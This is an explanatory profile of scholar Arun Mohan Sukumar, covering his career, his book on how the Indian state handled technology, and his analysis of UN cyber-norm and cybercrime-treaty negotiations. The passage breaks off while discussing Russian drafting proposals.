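# Arun Mohan Sukumar's career and his views on technology, cyber norms and AI

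## From law and journalism to think tank and university

Arun Mohan Sukumar is an Indian lawyer, former journalist and scholar of international relations. He studies how governments handle new technology and how they make rules for one another in cyberspace. From 2015 to 2019 he ran the technology work of the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. He then completed a doctorate at the Fletcher School of Tufts University in the United States and taught at Leiden University in the Netherlands. He is now an assistant professor at Ashoka University, outside Delhi. He also publishes as Arun Sukumar and Arun M. Sukumar. His first book, *Midnight's Machines* (2019), is a political history of technology in India. Most of his later papers are about UN talks on cybersecurity, and two are about artificial intelligence.

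Nearly everything publicly known about his career comes from short biographies issued by his employers, publishers and conference hosts. Such biographies usually rely on information from their subject. They agree on his main posts but give few years, so several of the dates below are inferred from changes in his byline.

### Law school, Fletcher and *The Hindu*

Sukumar trained as a lawyer at NALSAR University of Law in Hyderabad, then took a master's degree in law and diplomacy at Fletcher. He won the Leo Gross Prize there for the outstanding student of international law, according to Ashoka University's *Arun Sukumar*. *Arun Sukumar heads ORF’s Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative* (2017) appears to be ORF's own biography of him, posted that April on a blog about Indian foreign policy. It lists him as Fletcher's Douglas Dillon Fellow. He was writing for the press while still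 a student. His contributor's note in the Indian magazine The Caravan, *Arun Mohan Sukumar*, describes a Fletcher graduate student interested in how emerging powers, especially the BRICS countries (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa), could make international politics more democratic.

Before ORF, Sukumar was an assistant editor at *The Hindu*, one of India's main English-language dailies, and a senior fellow at the Centre for Communication Governance, a research centre on information law at National Law University Delhi. The newspaper job probably came first, since the 2017 biography lists it below the fellowship and such lists normally start with the most recent position. He held the fellowship at some point between 2013, when the centre opened according to *Centre for Communication Governance at NLU Delhi*, and mid-July 2015, when his byline already described him as a former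 senior fellow. It is unclear whether he joined *The Hindu* before or after his master's degree. He continued to write for the paper about foreign affairs after leaving its staff.

Two articles from July 2015 give a fair idea of his journalism. Both concern India's new position on who should run the internet. In June its IT minister, Ravi Shankar Prasad, had told a meeting of ICANN, the Californian corporation that manages the internet's domain name system, that India now favoured a "multistakeholder" model. This model involves companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments. The announcement surprised the Russians, who had long counted on India as an ally in keeping governments in charge.

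The first article, *A BRICS vision for the Internet* (2015), came out on 10 July, while the BRICS leaders were meeting in Ufa, Russia. In the full text, which BRICS Info reposted, Sukumar advised India to ignore the rhetoric about internet freedom and look at what each of the other members wanted. Russia wanted to draw attention to American sanctions on internet services in Crimea, which ICANN had to apply because it is a company under US law. China had found multistakeholder forums useful for promoting its firms, and its top cybersecurity official had just taken Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, to one in São Paulo. Brazil objected to ICANN's incorporation in the United States. South Africa spoke for the G77 bloc of developing countries and defended the role of governments.

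India, by contrast, was going to Ufa without a clear aim. Sukumar proposed that it support the institutions centred on the United States if ICANN reviewed its policies on domain auctions, trademarks and the register of website owners with developing countries in mind, and if American companies shared information about cyber threats with the Indian government. He also proposed that India signal its readiness to work with any country that wanted to reduce US companies' control over critical internet infrastructure.

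The Ufa declaration then stressed the role of national governments and the UN, which looked like a retreat from what Prasad had announced a month before. The following week, in *India's Internet Diplomacy*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Sukumar argued that India had not retreated. He reported that India had persuaded the others to drop the Russian draft's references to a "multilateral" system, and that a senior Indian foreign ministry official had reaffirmed the multistakeholder position at a UN consultation shortly after the ICANN meeting. He concluded that the government had adopted this position for strategic reasons, to make itself useful to Washington, since there was little demand for it inside India.

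That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is rather thin. By Sukumar's account, India had welcomed the multistakeholder model in 2012 and then contradicted itself at two later conferences. He attributed the earlier wavering to a disagreement between the foreign and IT ministries and wrote that it was over, but he didn't explain how it had ended, so a sceptic could have read Ufa as one more change of position. Sukumar did acknowledge that American surveillance and the unsettled question of who would oversee the domain name system could change India's course.

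### The Observer Research Foundation and CyFy

He probably joined ORF in the second half of 2015, since neither of the July 2015 bylines mentions it. *Arun Mohan Sukumar*, an author's note on the Indian business site Founding Fuel, dates his time as head of ORF's Technology Initiative to 2015–2019.

ORF works on public policy in many fields, from the economy to foreign affairs, and says it aims to help form policies for "a strong and prosperous India in a globalized world". Reliance Industries, the Indian energy and telecoms conglomerate, was its main backer for much of its history. This matters for a unit that works on internet policy because Reliance owns one of India's largest mobile networks.

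The unit that Sukumar headed was first called the Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative. He coordinated its research on internet governance, data protection and international norms, according to *Discussion of Indian Cyber Security Policy with Arun Mohan Sukumar*, an invitation from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung to a round table with him. At the event, Sukumar was to describe the cybersecurity bodies that the Indian government had set up and ask whether they could keep pace with changing threats. An open discussion would follow on encryption policy, the treaties under which states give each other evidence, and India's assessment of the Islamic State's online activity.

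CyFy, ORF's annual conference on cybersecurity and internet governance, was the most visible part of this work. The World Economic Forum's *Samir Saran* names Saran, ORF's president, as its founder; Sukumar co-chaired it. Sukumar wrote a 2016 essay on India, Pakistan and armed conflict in cyberspace for the conference's journal, *Digital Debates*, and co-edited the 2019 volume. Leiden University's *Arun Sukumar* lists the essay among his publications.

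The 2019 volume shows how CyFy was meant to work. It has five themes (the individual, livelihood, society, governance and conflict), and on each, one contributor makes a proposition and two others respond. The writers came from journalism, business, universities and think tanks. On the first theme, Nikhil Pahwa, founder of the Indian news site MediaNama, argued that people had lost control of their data and that governments were profiling their own citizens. Tanuj Bhojwani replied that complete individual freedom over digital networks had always been a fantasy.

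In their introduction to *Digital Debates*, Saran and Sukumar (2019) argued that large platforms and states now do much of the same work, such as regulating speech, creating jobs and protecting national security. Through their privacy policies, platforms also grant users rights that governments are reluctant to endorse, while treating people's data much as a state treats land it takes for public use. The editors hoped that CyFy would help close the gap between a system of sovereign territories and the networks that cross them. They called themselves optimists and conceded that most of their contributors were not. Their main reason for optimism was that these divisions are older than the internet, so technology offers a chance to repair institutions that were already failing. But the age of the divisions could as easily support pessimism, since problems that have outlasted a century of reform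 may well outlast the next attempt.

Sukumar later wrote with two contributors to that volume. Dennis Broeders became his colleague at Leiden, and Arindrajit Basu wrote with him about the UN's cybercrime negotiations.

### Advising on cyber norms

During the ORF years Sukumar also took part in international discussions of cyber norms, which are mostly non-binding expectations about how states should use digital networks, such as not deliberately damaging another state's critical infrastructure. Global Partners Digital (2019) explains that the term has no precise definition because there is no agreed definition of cyberspace. Non-binding norms can fill gaps while states disagree about how existing law applies, and states can later turn them into law. For most of the past two decades, states negotiated these norms mainly in the UN Group of Governmental Experts (UN GGE), a small body that met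 in six rounds between 2004 and 2021. States nominated its members, who were usually diplomats and had to reach consensus. In 2017 the members failed to agree on a report. The group had no permanent secretariat and relied on a support team, along with staff from the UN's disarmament office and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research.

That institute invited Sukumar to serve the UN GGE as an independent legal expert. The *Arun Sukumar heads ORF’s Cyber Security and Internet Governance Initiative* biography dates this to shortly before April 2017 but does not describe the work. An outside lawyer in such a role can give the negotiators legal analysis, but only members nominated by states can bargain over the text or block it.

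Sukumar also joined India's official delegation to the consultations on the Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. Legal experts wrote the manual with sponsorship from NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. They asked governments for their views but kept control of the text. The World Economic Forum's *A glimpse into the future of the digital economy* calls Sukumar the delegation's "non-governmental representative". In that role he could observe how Indian officials approached the law of armed conflict in cyberspace and offer them his own opinion.

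His third role was in India, where the National Security Advisor, who advises the prime minister on security, set up a group on cyber norms in 2017 with members from inside and outside government. Founding Fuel lists Sukumar as a member and says the group's subject was rules of conduct for businesses as well as states. This was probably his best chance to influence policy, since such a group can affect a country's position before its diplomats present it abroad. However, none of his biographies mentions a recommendation the group made or a policy it changed.

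The Asia-Pacific Regional Internet Governance Forum also elected Sukumar vice-chair for 2015–17, and he sat on a World Economic Forum council on the digital economy from 2016 to 2019. Both bodies discuss policy but do not make rules. Throughout this period, he held no government office and had no authority to commit India to anything.

### Doctorate, Leiden and Ashoka

By the time *Midnight's Machines* appeared in November 2019, Sukumar had left ORF. He was working towards a doctorate at Fletcher and was a junior fellow at its centre for international law. While a student there, he signed a statement from an Oxford institute, which argued that international law should protect against ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. The Fletcher School's *Oxford Statement on International Law Protections in Cyberspace* names him and Tom Dannenbaum as signatories.

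He finished his doctorate between the end of 2020 and 2023. The World Economic Forum's *Arun Mohan Sukumar* describes him as a PhD candidate and mentions that Bloomberg had picked his book as one of the best of 2020. A later biography, EU Cyber Direct's *Arun Sukumar*, describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at Leiden and lists a volume he co-edited, which was published in 2023, as forthcoming.

None of these biographies gives the dissertation's title or summarizes its argument. The nearest thing to it on the public record is *Ruling by Norms* (2026), a book by Sukumar that the Dutch publisher Brill scheduled for 20 August 2026. It draws on 67 interviews with diplomats, lawyers and technical experts and on nine months spent observing cybersecurity negotiations. Sukumar argues that discussion of informal norms became entangled over two decades with discussion of what existing international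 law requires. In his account, this gave technical experts who had joined to help with the norms a say in the law, on questions such as election hacking and sovereignty. He calls this "creeping expertise". The book may well have begun as the dissertation, since long fieldwork on a narrow question is typical of doctoral research, but Brill does not present it as a dissertation.

Sukumar joined Leiden as a postdoctoral fellow in its Hague Program on International Cyber Security, and then became a permanent assistant professor at its Institute of Security and Global Affairs. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs funded the programme's activities through a grant, so some of his research on UN cyber diplomacy had the support of a government that takes part in it. He, Broeders and Monica Kello disclosed the grant in their journal article on the subject. He published most of his academic work in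 these years, including the chapter and the conference paper on AI.

Sukumar most likely moved from Leiden University to Ashoka University in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Leiden's list of his publications ends in 2024, and Brill's advance notice for the August 2026 book already placed him at Ashoka and described Leiden as a former employer. Ashoka's *Arun Sukumar joins the Department of International Relations* is undated but describes him as a former Leiden assistant professor, and his profile there includes work published as late as April 2025. Lawfare's *Arun M. Sukumar*, the author's note on an American site about law and national security, also lists him as an assistant professor of international relations at Ashoka. Leiden's staff directory has an undated entry for him as an assistant professor with an office in The Hague, but this is weak evidence that he stayed on there, since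 universities are often slow to remove people who have left.

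## How the Indian state has handled technology

In *Midnight's Machines*, his main work from the ORF years, Sukumar argues that Indian governments have pursued two projects since independence in 1947. The first is the familiar one of developing technology. Every prime minister has taken a close interest in it, and the state has built nuclear and space programmes as well as simpler devices like solar stoves and mechanized bullock carts. The second was to influence what citizens thought about machines. Sukumar believes governments did this largely to hide how little modern technology India could develop by itself, and that they had little success in modernizing the country this way.

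Indian leaders kept changing their message to citizens about technology. They asked people to cultivate a "scientific temper", a habit of reasoning from evidence, and then warned them against becoming slaves to machines. They celebrated rocket launches and also praised *jugaad*, improvising a cheap fix from whatever is at hand. These ideas don't strictly contradict each other, since one can reason scientifically and still worry about depending on machines. But in Sukumar's account, governments tended to praise the technology they could show off and urge restraint when they couldn't supply what people wanted.

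### Nehru and the solar cooker

Sukumar is much less impressed than most by Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, who is usually remembered as the great modernizer behind India's dams and laboratories. In a passage quoted in *Building India's technological edifice* (Sundar, 2020), Sukumar writes that Nehru industrialized the country reluctantly. He thinks the most serious charge against Nehru is that he hesitated to expose Indians to "everyday technologies", the historian David Arnold's term for modern amenities that make life more convenient.

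One of his examples is the Community Development Scheme of 1952, a programme for rural infrastructure and food production that was also meant to accustom villagers to modern techniques. The government judged it a failure. According to Shankar Sunil Nair's review in The Wire, *How Nehru's Politics Hobbled Modern India's Use of Technology for Development*, Sukumar blames Nehru's doubts about technology, which he sees in the scheme's lack of investment in tractors and synthetic fertilizer.

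Another case is the solar cooker. In March 1952 the *Times of India* reported that Nehru had dined on vegetables cooked by sunlight. The National Physical Laboratory, a state research institute, had designed the cooker and expected it to sell for 50 rupees. In *The cooker affair* (2020), an extract from the book, Sukumar argues that its faults should have stopped the project. Few villagers could afford one, cooking with it took a lot of work, and it was useless just after sunrise, when most labourers left for the fields. The government promoted it anyway, and the foreign press covered it. India gave the design to Egypt for free. Southern Rhodesia ordered four cookers and never ordered again. Four years after Nehru's dinner, the *Times of India* was calling the project an "utter failure".

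Sukumar attributes a great deal, perhaps too much, to the stove episode. He writes that eminent scientists found out how harsh public criticism could be and retreated to their laboratories, and he cites one account that the episode set applied science back by at least a decade. He also mentions a survey from the late 1960s in which more than half of the scientists at the laboratory's parent organization wanted to move abroad, but he acknowledges that India had been debating its brain drain since independence.

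The damage to public trust is easier to believe. N. Dayasindhu, who chronicles the history of Indian IT, opens his favourable review, *Why Indian technology projects haven't made global impact* (Founding Fuel, 2020), with his father, who is in his eighties, still distrusts anything solar and remembers the cooker as a con. This is only one man's memory, but it fits Sukumar's argument.

### Indira Gandhi and "appropriate technology"

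Nehru's daughter, Indira Gandhi, who governed for most of the period from 1966 to 1984, made restraint official doctrine. The idea came from the economist Ernst Schumacher, whom India's Planning Commission had invited in 1961. He recommended technology that employed many people and used little foreign currency. He also suggested that India replace its five-year industrial plans with a program in which every citizen planted a tree each year. Nehru's advisers turned him down. By the time Schumacher published *Small is Beautiful* in 1973, "appropriate technology" was fashionable in the Western counterculture, and Indira Gandhi's government took it up.

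Sukumar calls Schumacher's outlook "foolish romanticism" and says it gave the government a story to cover up its failure to industrialize. Aravindan Neelakandan, who reviewed the book for the right-of-centre magazine Swarajya in April 2020, quotes Sukumar's comparison of India with the United States. Sukumar writes that the American counterculture brought computing closer to individuals, while in India the same ideas helped the state build a bureaucracy that kept everyday technology away from them.

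Nair, then a graduate student in the history of science, considers this one of the best parts of the book. He especially likes how Sukumar exposes the government's double standard. The government tightened controls on imported technology in the name of small-scale methods while spending heavily on a nuclear programme that, according to Nair's summary, generated no electricity in its first two decades. Sukumar is also sceptical of the space agency's famous thrift, which he attributes partly to its scientists' low pay.

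### Computers

Sukumar's thesis depends most on computers, because the government reversed its message about them. In the 1970s it described them as expensive machines that would destroy jobs, which Sukumar interprets as an excuse for its failure to build them. In the 1980s, under Rajiv Gandhi, it urged people to welcome computers and met fierce resistance.

Much of *India built a visionary nationwide computer network*, an extract from the book on Scroll.in, concerns Narsimhiah Seshagiri, the head of the National Informatics Centre. Seshagiri had impressed Rajiv Gandhi by producing, in six months, the software that linked 17 venues of the 1982 Asian Games. When Gandhi became prime minister in 1984, Seshagiri had a draft computer policy ready, and the government adopted it with minor changes. The price of personal computers then fell steeply.

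Left-wing intellectuals and senior scientists objected that India would be left with "screwdriver technology", assembling parts made in other countries. They also said the new rules on software exports would turn Indian programmers into cheap labour for American companies. The criticism was so strong that Gandhi considered abolishing the Department of Electronics. Seshagiri later recalled that, about a year and a half before the 1989 election, Gandhi seemed to have received advice that his "computer boys" were giving the ruling Congress party a bad name.

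Seshagiri planned NICNET, a satellite network connecting government computers across the country, at an estimated cost of 2.4 billion rupees over three years. The finance minister, V.P. Singh, advised him to set it up before asking the cabinet for approval. NICNET started in 1987 and reached nearly every district by 1989. Officials who had long thought of computers as "evil" could now search for records held anywhere in India. The agriculture ministry used NICNET to monitor reservoirs, and in 1991 the network linked the Supreme Court with the high courts.

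NICNET did much less for everyone else. Sukumar contrasts it with the Apple II, which brought computers into American classrooms. He blames its secretive, centralized management. A small group in the prime minister's office made the decisions without consulting the state governments, which then refused to share their data until the central government agreed to cover all the costs.

This is good evidence that politicians feared a public reaction, since they would otherwise have had little reason to start a national network without the cabinet's approval. It is weaker evidence about the public, because the opponents in the story are mostly intellectuals, scientists, party colleagues and state governments. Some of the hostility may not have been about computers. Sharma's *'Mr. Clean' and his 'computer boys'* describes how Rajiv Gandhi also used technocrats, computers and large-scale data collection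 to manage the Congress party's internal affairs. Party politicians who lost influence as a result would have had reason to resent the computer boys, whatever they thought of computers.

Sukumar also describes how India, caught between the United States and Japan as they competed for technological leadership in the 1980s, had to settle for an American supercomputer that was inferior to the Japanese one. He concludes from this and similar cases that officials should interfere as little as possible in such choices and let the market decide.

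Chakravarty replies in *Technology and government*, an otherwise admiring review, that nobody can verify what would have happened if India had chosen differently. He adds that private companies also misjudge what is "appropriate" for India, as Tata Motors did with its Nano car. The supercomputer seems an odd example for Sukumar's argument, because if diplomatic pressure kept India from getting the better machine, a private Indian buyer might well have faced the same pressure.

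### Modi and Malaviya

The final part of the book covers the period after India opened its economy in the 1990s. The IT industry grew by selling services abroad, helped by demand for fixes for the Y2K date bug, and the state later built Aadhaar, its national identity system. Narendra Modi, prime minister since 2014, wants to apply technology to everything from fisheries to prisons. Sukumar grants that Modi came to power at a favourable moment, but he also sees an ideological difference. In his account, the Congress party worries that technology could corrupt society, while Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) embraces it as a disruptive force.

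Sukumar traces the BJP's attitude to technology back to Madan Mohan Malaviya, a Hindu nationalist and leader of the independence movement who believed that India's future lay in industry. He calls Malaviya the founding father of the ideology behind "Make in India", Modi's campaign to expand manufacturing. He compares Malaviya's vision to that of Meiji Japan, whose leaders treated industrialization as a way to build a nation as well as an economy.

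Neelakandan finds the link to Malaviya unconvincing. He points out that Modi's political movement has drawn on many other thinkers, some closer to Gandhi's caution about machines. Deendayal Upadhyaya, the main ideologue of the BJP's predecessor, criticized Soviet-style planning and the technology that came with it. Neelakandan argues that V.D. Savarkar would have been a better choice if Sukumar wanted an enthusiast for machines. He thinks Modi's programme comes largely from *India 2020*, A.P.J. Abdul Kalam and Y.S. Rajan's bestseller about using technology for national development.

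His case against the contrast between the parties is stronger, because part of it comes from Sukumar's own book. Sukumar writes that the Sangh, the family of Hindu nationalist organizations to which the BJP belongs, has no special affinity for technology, and that one of its groups is uncomfortable with Modi's enthusiasm. In Congress, Nehru called large dams holier than any temple but later complained of a "disease of gigantism". Both traditions therefore seem to be divided internally over technology, as well as differing from each other.

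Neelakandan also accuses Sukumar of presenting an attack on the BJP as history. This charge is less persuasive, since Sukumar's harshest criticism is of Nehru and Indira Gandhi, both of the Congress party. Neelakandan does not show that Modi took his programme from *India 2020*, either. Both writers infer a politician's motives from books and speeches that resemble his policies, which is a weak method.

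### Did the message matter?

The RNG Foundation's *Winners 2019* lists Sukumar as the non-fiction book winner in that year's Ramnath Goenka journalism awards. The New India Foundation shortlisted *Midnight's Machines* for its 2020 book prize, according to India Education Diary's *Kamaladevi Chattopadhyay NIF Book Prize 2020 Shortlist* (2020). Historians also praised the book in cover endorsements, which count for less than reviews because publishers solicit them. New Asian Writing's *Penguin to publish Midnight's Machines* quotes Arnold, who calls the book a "masterpiece", and Gyan Prakash, who praises its account of how politics shaped India's technology.

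The best argument for Sukumar's thesis is that it explains why the state disparaged computers in one decade and promoted them in the next, and why it advertised a stove that its intended users could not afford. These look like the actions of governments that cared a great deal about appearances. Poverty does not explain them, though it would have slowed the adoption of computers in any case, because few people could afford them.

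It is harder to show that the messages had much effect. Khan (2020), in *A Mechanical History of India*, admires the book's archival research and range but says that it fails to provoke a deeper debate about causality and power. Khan's point about causality seems right to me, because official warnings about computers coincided with high prices, import controls and a shortage of foreign currency, any of which could have kept computers out of people's hands. One could try to separate these causes by comparing India with a country of similar income whose leaders had welcomed computers, or by looking for evidence that people's opinions changed after the government's message did.

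In an interview with Happymon Jacob for The Wire, Sukumar said the leaders' motives ranged from philosophical and moral concerns to plain politics. Those motives help explain why the leaders tried to manage opinion, but not whether they succeeded. Sukumar does not appear to have answered Khan or Neelakandan in print.

Nair makes the related complaint that ordinary people hardly appear in the book except in surveys. He argues that opposition to state projects often came from people who had lost land or received none of the benefits, and that Sukumar neglects caste and trade unions. This matters particularly for computers, because a clerk who opposed them in the 1980s may have absorbed the government's earlier warnings or may simply have expected to lose a job.

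The choice of sources is another weakness. Anurag Kanaujia, in *India's Technological History through the Looking Glass* (2020), notes that Sukumar examines none of the four science and technology policies that India issued between 1958 and 2013. One of them, the Technology Policy Statement of 1983, came just before Rajiv Gandhi's computer policy, so it could have helped show when and why the official view changed. Dayasindhu regrets that Sukumar leaves out electronic voting machines, an Indian digital technology introduced when many voters could not read. They would have been a useful test, because the state seems to have both developed the machines and persuaded the public to accept them.

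In *Computing in the Age of Decolonization*, Banerjee (2026) gives foreign pressure much more weight than Sukumar does in explaining why India failed to build computers. His main example is TIFRAC, a computer that engineers at the Tata Institute of Fundamental Research completed in 1960, although they had never really seen a working one. It was as fast as IBM's machines, and the engineers planned to add memory as their needs grew.

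Two events ruined the plan, according to MIT News' *The tech revolution that wasn't*. In 1957 IBM released the programming language FORTRAN, which needed four times as much memory as TIFRAC had. In 1958 India ran short of foreign currency, and its creditors, led by the United States, made rescue loans conditional on opening its markets to Western capital. India could no longer afford to import the extra memory, and TIFRAC was obsolete almost as soon as it was finished.

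Banerjee blames domestic choices as well as foreign pressure. India forced IBM out in 1978, which might have given local manufacturers an opening, but by then an influential group was arguing for the quicker profits of software services. He thinks this turn to private-sector services is a large part of why India lost its chance to make computers, whereas Sukumar generally wants the state to leave such choices to the market. Their accounts are compatible on one point, since a government that could not build computers because of foreign pressure would have had just as much reason to tell its citizens that they did not need them.

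## How rules for states in cyberspace should be made

In June 2017 the fifth UN GGE broke up without a report. In *The UN GGE Failed. Is International Law in Cyberspace Doomed As Well?*, which Lawfare published that July, Sukumar argued that the group's members had fought over general statements about international law and given up cyber norms that would have done more good. His book *Midnight's Machines*, published two years later, similarly complained that Indian politicians cared too much about declarations.

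### The failure of the fifth UN GGE

The members could not agree on draft paragraph 34, which dealt with how international law applies to states' use of digital technology. Earlier groups had accepted in 2013 and 2015 that international law, including the UN Charter, does apply. The new draft also covered self-defence, the law of armed conflict and countermeasures. Self-defence allows a state to use force in response to an "armed attack". The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, obliges armies, among other things, to distinguish between fighters and civilians. Countermeasures, such as hacking back, are normally unlawful acts that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer stop.

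Sukumar thought that military interests explained the dispute better than the legal arguments did. Cuba complained that the draft equated malicious use of computers with armed attack, but he suspected that Cuba and others wanted to keep cyber operations as a weapon against stronger opponents. He also suspected they feared that those opponents would claim a right to reply with conventional force. Russia may have had the same worry about the United States. India might welcome a right of self-defence, since it would want the option of answering a Pakistani cyber operation with conventional force.

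China had argued that applying the law of armed conflict to cyberspace would legitimize military activity there. Sukumar believed that states with fast-growing cyber arsenals were in fact buying time to test how new weapons affected civilian networks. Because the United States had a clear lead in offensive capabilities, it wanted the group to recognize countermeasures. Other states feared rash reprisals and did not want the most advanced militaries to write the rules.

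According to two negotiators Sukumar cites, the group had made progress on several norms before the talks collapsed:

- It had agreed on what "knowingly" means in the 2015 norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for unlawful acts.
- It had agreed to take steps against the spread of malicious cyber tools.
- It had sought to stop companies from carrying out cyberattacks on third parties, including those in other countries.
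- It had come close to declaring attacks on critical functions of the domain name system unacceptable.

Sukumar wrote that all of this was now lost. He called the fight over paragraph 34 a strategic mistake by the major powers, which had asked other states to affirm legal principles without spelling them out or understanding what they would mean for military strategy. He would have preferred norms that helped states carry out their existing legal obligations.

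Sukumar sources his account of the norms fairly well but mostly infers the states' motives. Cuba was the only objector to publish its reasons, according to *International Cyber Law Politicized* (2017), an article on Just Security, an American site about law and security. His explanation of Russia's motives fits its position as the militarily weaker rival of the United States. He doesn't give enough support for his suggestion that China and others were stalling so they could test weapons.

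An article in Just Security put almost all the blame on the objectors and called the disputed points legal "soft-balls". The International Court of Justice had held that the right of self-defence applies whatever weapon an attacker uses. The law of armed conflict governs how states fight and does not make it lawful to start a war, so Cuba was wrong to think that mentioning it would legitimize one. Some objectors also doubted that a victim could reliably identify its attacker, but that problem of evidence does not affect whether the right exists. The article concluded that a few states had politicized settled law, perhaps to deny the West a legal justification for responding to those states' operations.

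Sukumar would have agreed with much of this. He called the objection about "militarisation" untenable and suspected that the objectors wanted to avoid retaliation. He disagreed with Just Security over whether the paragraph was worth fighting for, because he worried that a right to countermeasures would encourage destabilizing conduct. Just Security's best reply is that the law on countermeasures also restrains the victim, since a state that retaliates against the wrong country breaks the law even if its mistake was reasonable. If states say nothing about countermeasures, that limit also goes unstated.

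The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published a gloomier assessment, *The UN GGE is dead*. The paper argued that diplomats had tried to create norms from the top down, without the history of shared practice that norms need. It recommended that governments build customary law through their own conduct and deal with the most serious attacks through national red lines and military doctrines. It also proposed that the UN General Assembly discuss incidents that fall short of an armed attack, such as the 2016 hack of the US Democratic Party.

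### What the UN did next

The UN process continued. In 2018 the General Assembly set up a sixth GGE, at American urging, and an Open-Ended Working Group for all member states, at Russia's. Both produced consensus reports in 2021. ECFR was more accurate about national positions. By then more than a dozen states had publicly called sovereignty a binding rule in cyberspace, while Britain maintained that it is only a principle. Sukumar had also predicted that the failure would lead states to set out their own doctrines.

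Just Security's *The Sixth United Nations GGE and International Law in Cyberspace* (2021) describes how the new GGE report handled the old disputes. The report named international humanitarian law, limited it to situations of armed conflict, and added that recalling its principles "by no means legitimizes or encourages conflict", which answers Cuba's objection. The report again noted an "inherent right" of states, the Charter's phrase for self-defence, but did not use the term "self-defence" or explicitly mention countermeasures.

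This outcome supports part of each 2017 reading. Russia and China accepted the law of armed conflict within four years, which suggests that their earlier refusal was more political than legal, as Just Security had argued. But the group reached agreement by leaving self-defence and countermeasures vague and putting much of its effort into the 11 voluntary norms from 2015. It explained what each norm meant and how states could comply, including the norm against knowingly allowing misuse of territory. This approach was close to what Sukumar had recommended, but the outcome also shows that he was too pessimistic when he wrote that the earlier gains were lost.

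The UN has continued in this direction. In July 2025 a second Open-Ended Working Group agreed by consensus to create the Global Mechanism, a permanent forum for all member states that was to begin work in 2026. The forum inherited the voluntary norms, but there was still no treaty. We can't tell from these agreements whether norms change what states do. The 2021 report came soon after the SolarWinds espionage campaign and repeated interference in elections, so the members of the group behind it could evidently agree on norms while some of them were attacking one another.

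### Why the norms stay voluntary

Sukumar's later work focuses more on explaining why states keep producing norms than on recommending them. In *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime*, Sukumar, Broeders and Kello (2024) ask why a field so important to national security has almost no binding rules. They call an institution informal if it has no founding treaty or charter and no permanent secretariat. Such bodies can only issue non-binding guidelines. The article, which introduces a journal's special issue, maps the institutions involved and reinterprets existing research and UN documents. It does not test its explanation statistically.

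In 1998, Russia asked the UN to regulate "information weapons". The United States thought it was ahead and did not want a treaty to constrain it, and Western governments suspected Russia of trying to restrict speech online. They negotiated the Russian proposals down to a group that would examine relevant concepts, which became the UN GGE. Russia and China wanted binding rules but kept taking part. Sukumar and colleagues suggest that Russia values almost any negotiation that dilutes American dominance. Its former chief negotiator argued that one judges wine by the drink, not the bottle. China believes that informal norms will shape whatever binding rules come later.

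Companies reinforce the pattern because they own much of the infrastructure and already set many of the standards. A 2013 export-control agreement restricted "intrusion software" so broadly that it covered ordinary security research, and in 2017 companies and researchers persuaded states to add exemptions. Insurers at Lloyd's have written their own definition of a wartime cyber operation so that they can exclude such operations from coverage. Microsoft fits the pattern less well, because it promoted voluntary principles in 2013 but called for a binding "Digital Geneva Convention" in 2017.

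The article's most original claim is that informality lasts because cyber norms are so closely tied to law. Since 2013 every UN GGE report has put "norms, rules and principles" in a single section. Negotiators treat the agreed norms almost as precedents, and China and Russia resisted a proposal to place a separate section on international law above the norms. States can therefore use a voluntary norm to signal how they interpret the law without formally committing themselves, which makes informal talks more valuable to them. The 2017 failure seems to have barely weakened the GGE's central position.

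This is plausible, but a simpler explanation might be enough. If the great powers cannot agree on a treaty, voluntary norms are the only option left, however lawyers phrase them. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to find a similar field in which norms had no connection to law and see whether states lost interest in them. The paper leaves the question of how other institutions came to copy the UN GGE's approach to future research.

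The article also modifies Sukumar's view from 2017, when he treated norms and statements about law as competing uses of diplomats' time and thought norms were the better one. By 2024 he and his co-authors were arguing that a norm is often a weaker form of a statement about law. *Ruling by Norms*, his 2026 book, extends this argument to the experts who helped write the norms. He has not reversed himself, since even in 2017 he valued norms partly because they would help states meet their legal obligations. But he no longer presents informality as clearly the better route. In the 2024 article, he and his co-authors write that the persistence of informality is "not necessarily a desirable outcome" and note that many states want more clarity and a regular forum.

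Ashoka University lists Sukumar as a co-editor of *Building an International Cybersecurity Regime* (2023), a volume on multistakeholder diplomacy. Sukumar, Broeders and Delerue (2023) edited *Responsible behaviour in cyberspace*, a collection that grew out of a conference and compares how different regions understand cyber norms.

### China, Russia and the cybercrime treaty

Cybercrime is the main exception to this informality. The Budapest Convention of 2001, which the Council of Europe drew up, already binds its members to criminalize certain acts and help one another investigate them. According to Lawfare, Russia took part in the negotiations but rejected the convention because of a provision that it said weakened a state's control over evidence on its territory. In 2019 Russia persuaded the General Assembly to start work on a UN cybercrime treaty.

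In *Back to the territorial state*, Sukumar and Basu (2024) argue that Russia and China also used these cybercrime negotiations to try to weaken the "liberal cyber order", in which data crosses borders freely and private companies help to set the rules. This order favours the West, since most of the big technology companies are based there and its intelligence agencies can exploit open networks. Russia and China had failed to get binding rules on cybersecurity elsewhere, so they tried to put them in a treaty about crime.

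Sukumar and Basu examined six negotiating documents that show which state proposed each change, from Russia's 2021 draft to the marked-up text of September 2023. They also watched recordings of the public sessions, and they sorted the proposals by purpose. Some proposals would have constrained Western cyber operations. Russia wanted to criminalize software that could damage critical information systems or even copy data from them, which would cover espionage. China proposed that states should not bypass security measures to collect data stored abroad.

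Other proposals would have given governments more power over people and companies. Russia opposed clauses that would let a state refuse to help with a prosecution for a political offence, or with one motivated by a suspect's race or religion. It also claimed jurisdiction over acts committed abroad if they had effects at home, whereas China wanted a "true and sufficient" link. Both countries wanted to criminalize providing a digital service intending others to use it to commit an offence. If the list of offences were broad enough, that could threaten private messaging apps and the virtual private networks people use to get around censorship.

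The Budapest Convention prohibits certain acts done "without right", which leaves room for legitimate activities such as security testing. Russia preferred the word "unlawful", which would let each government's own laws decide which acts are prohibited.

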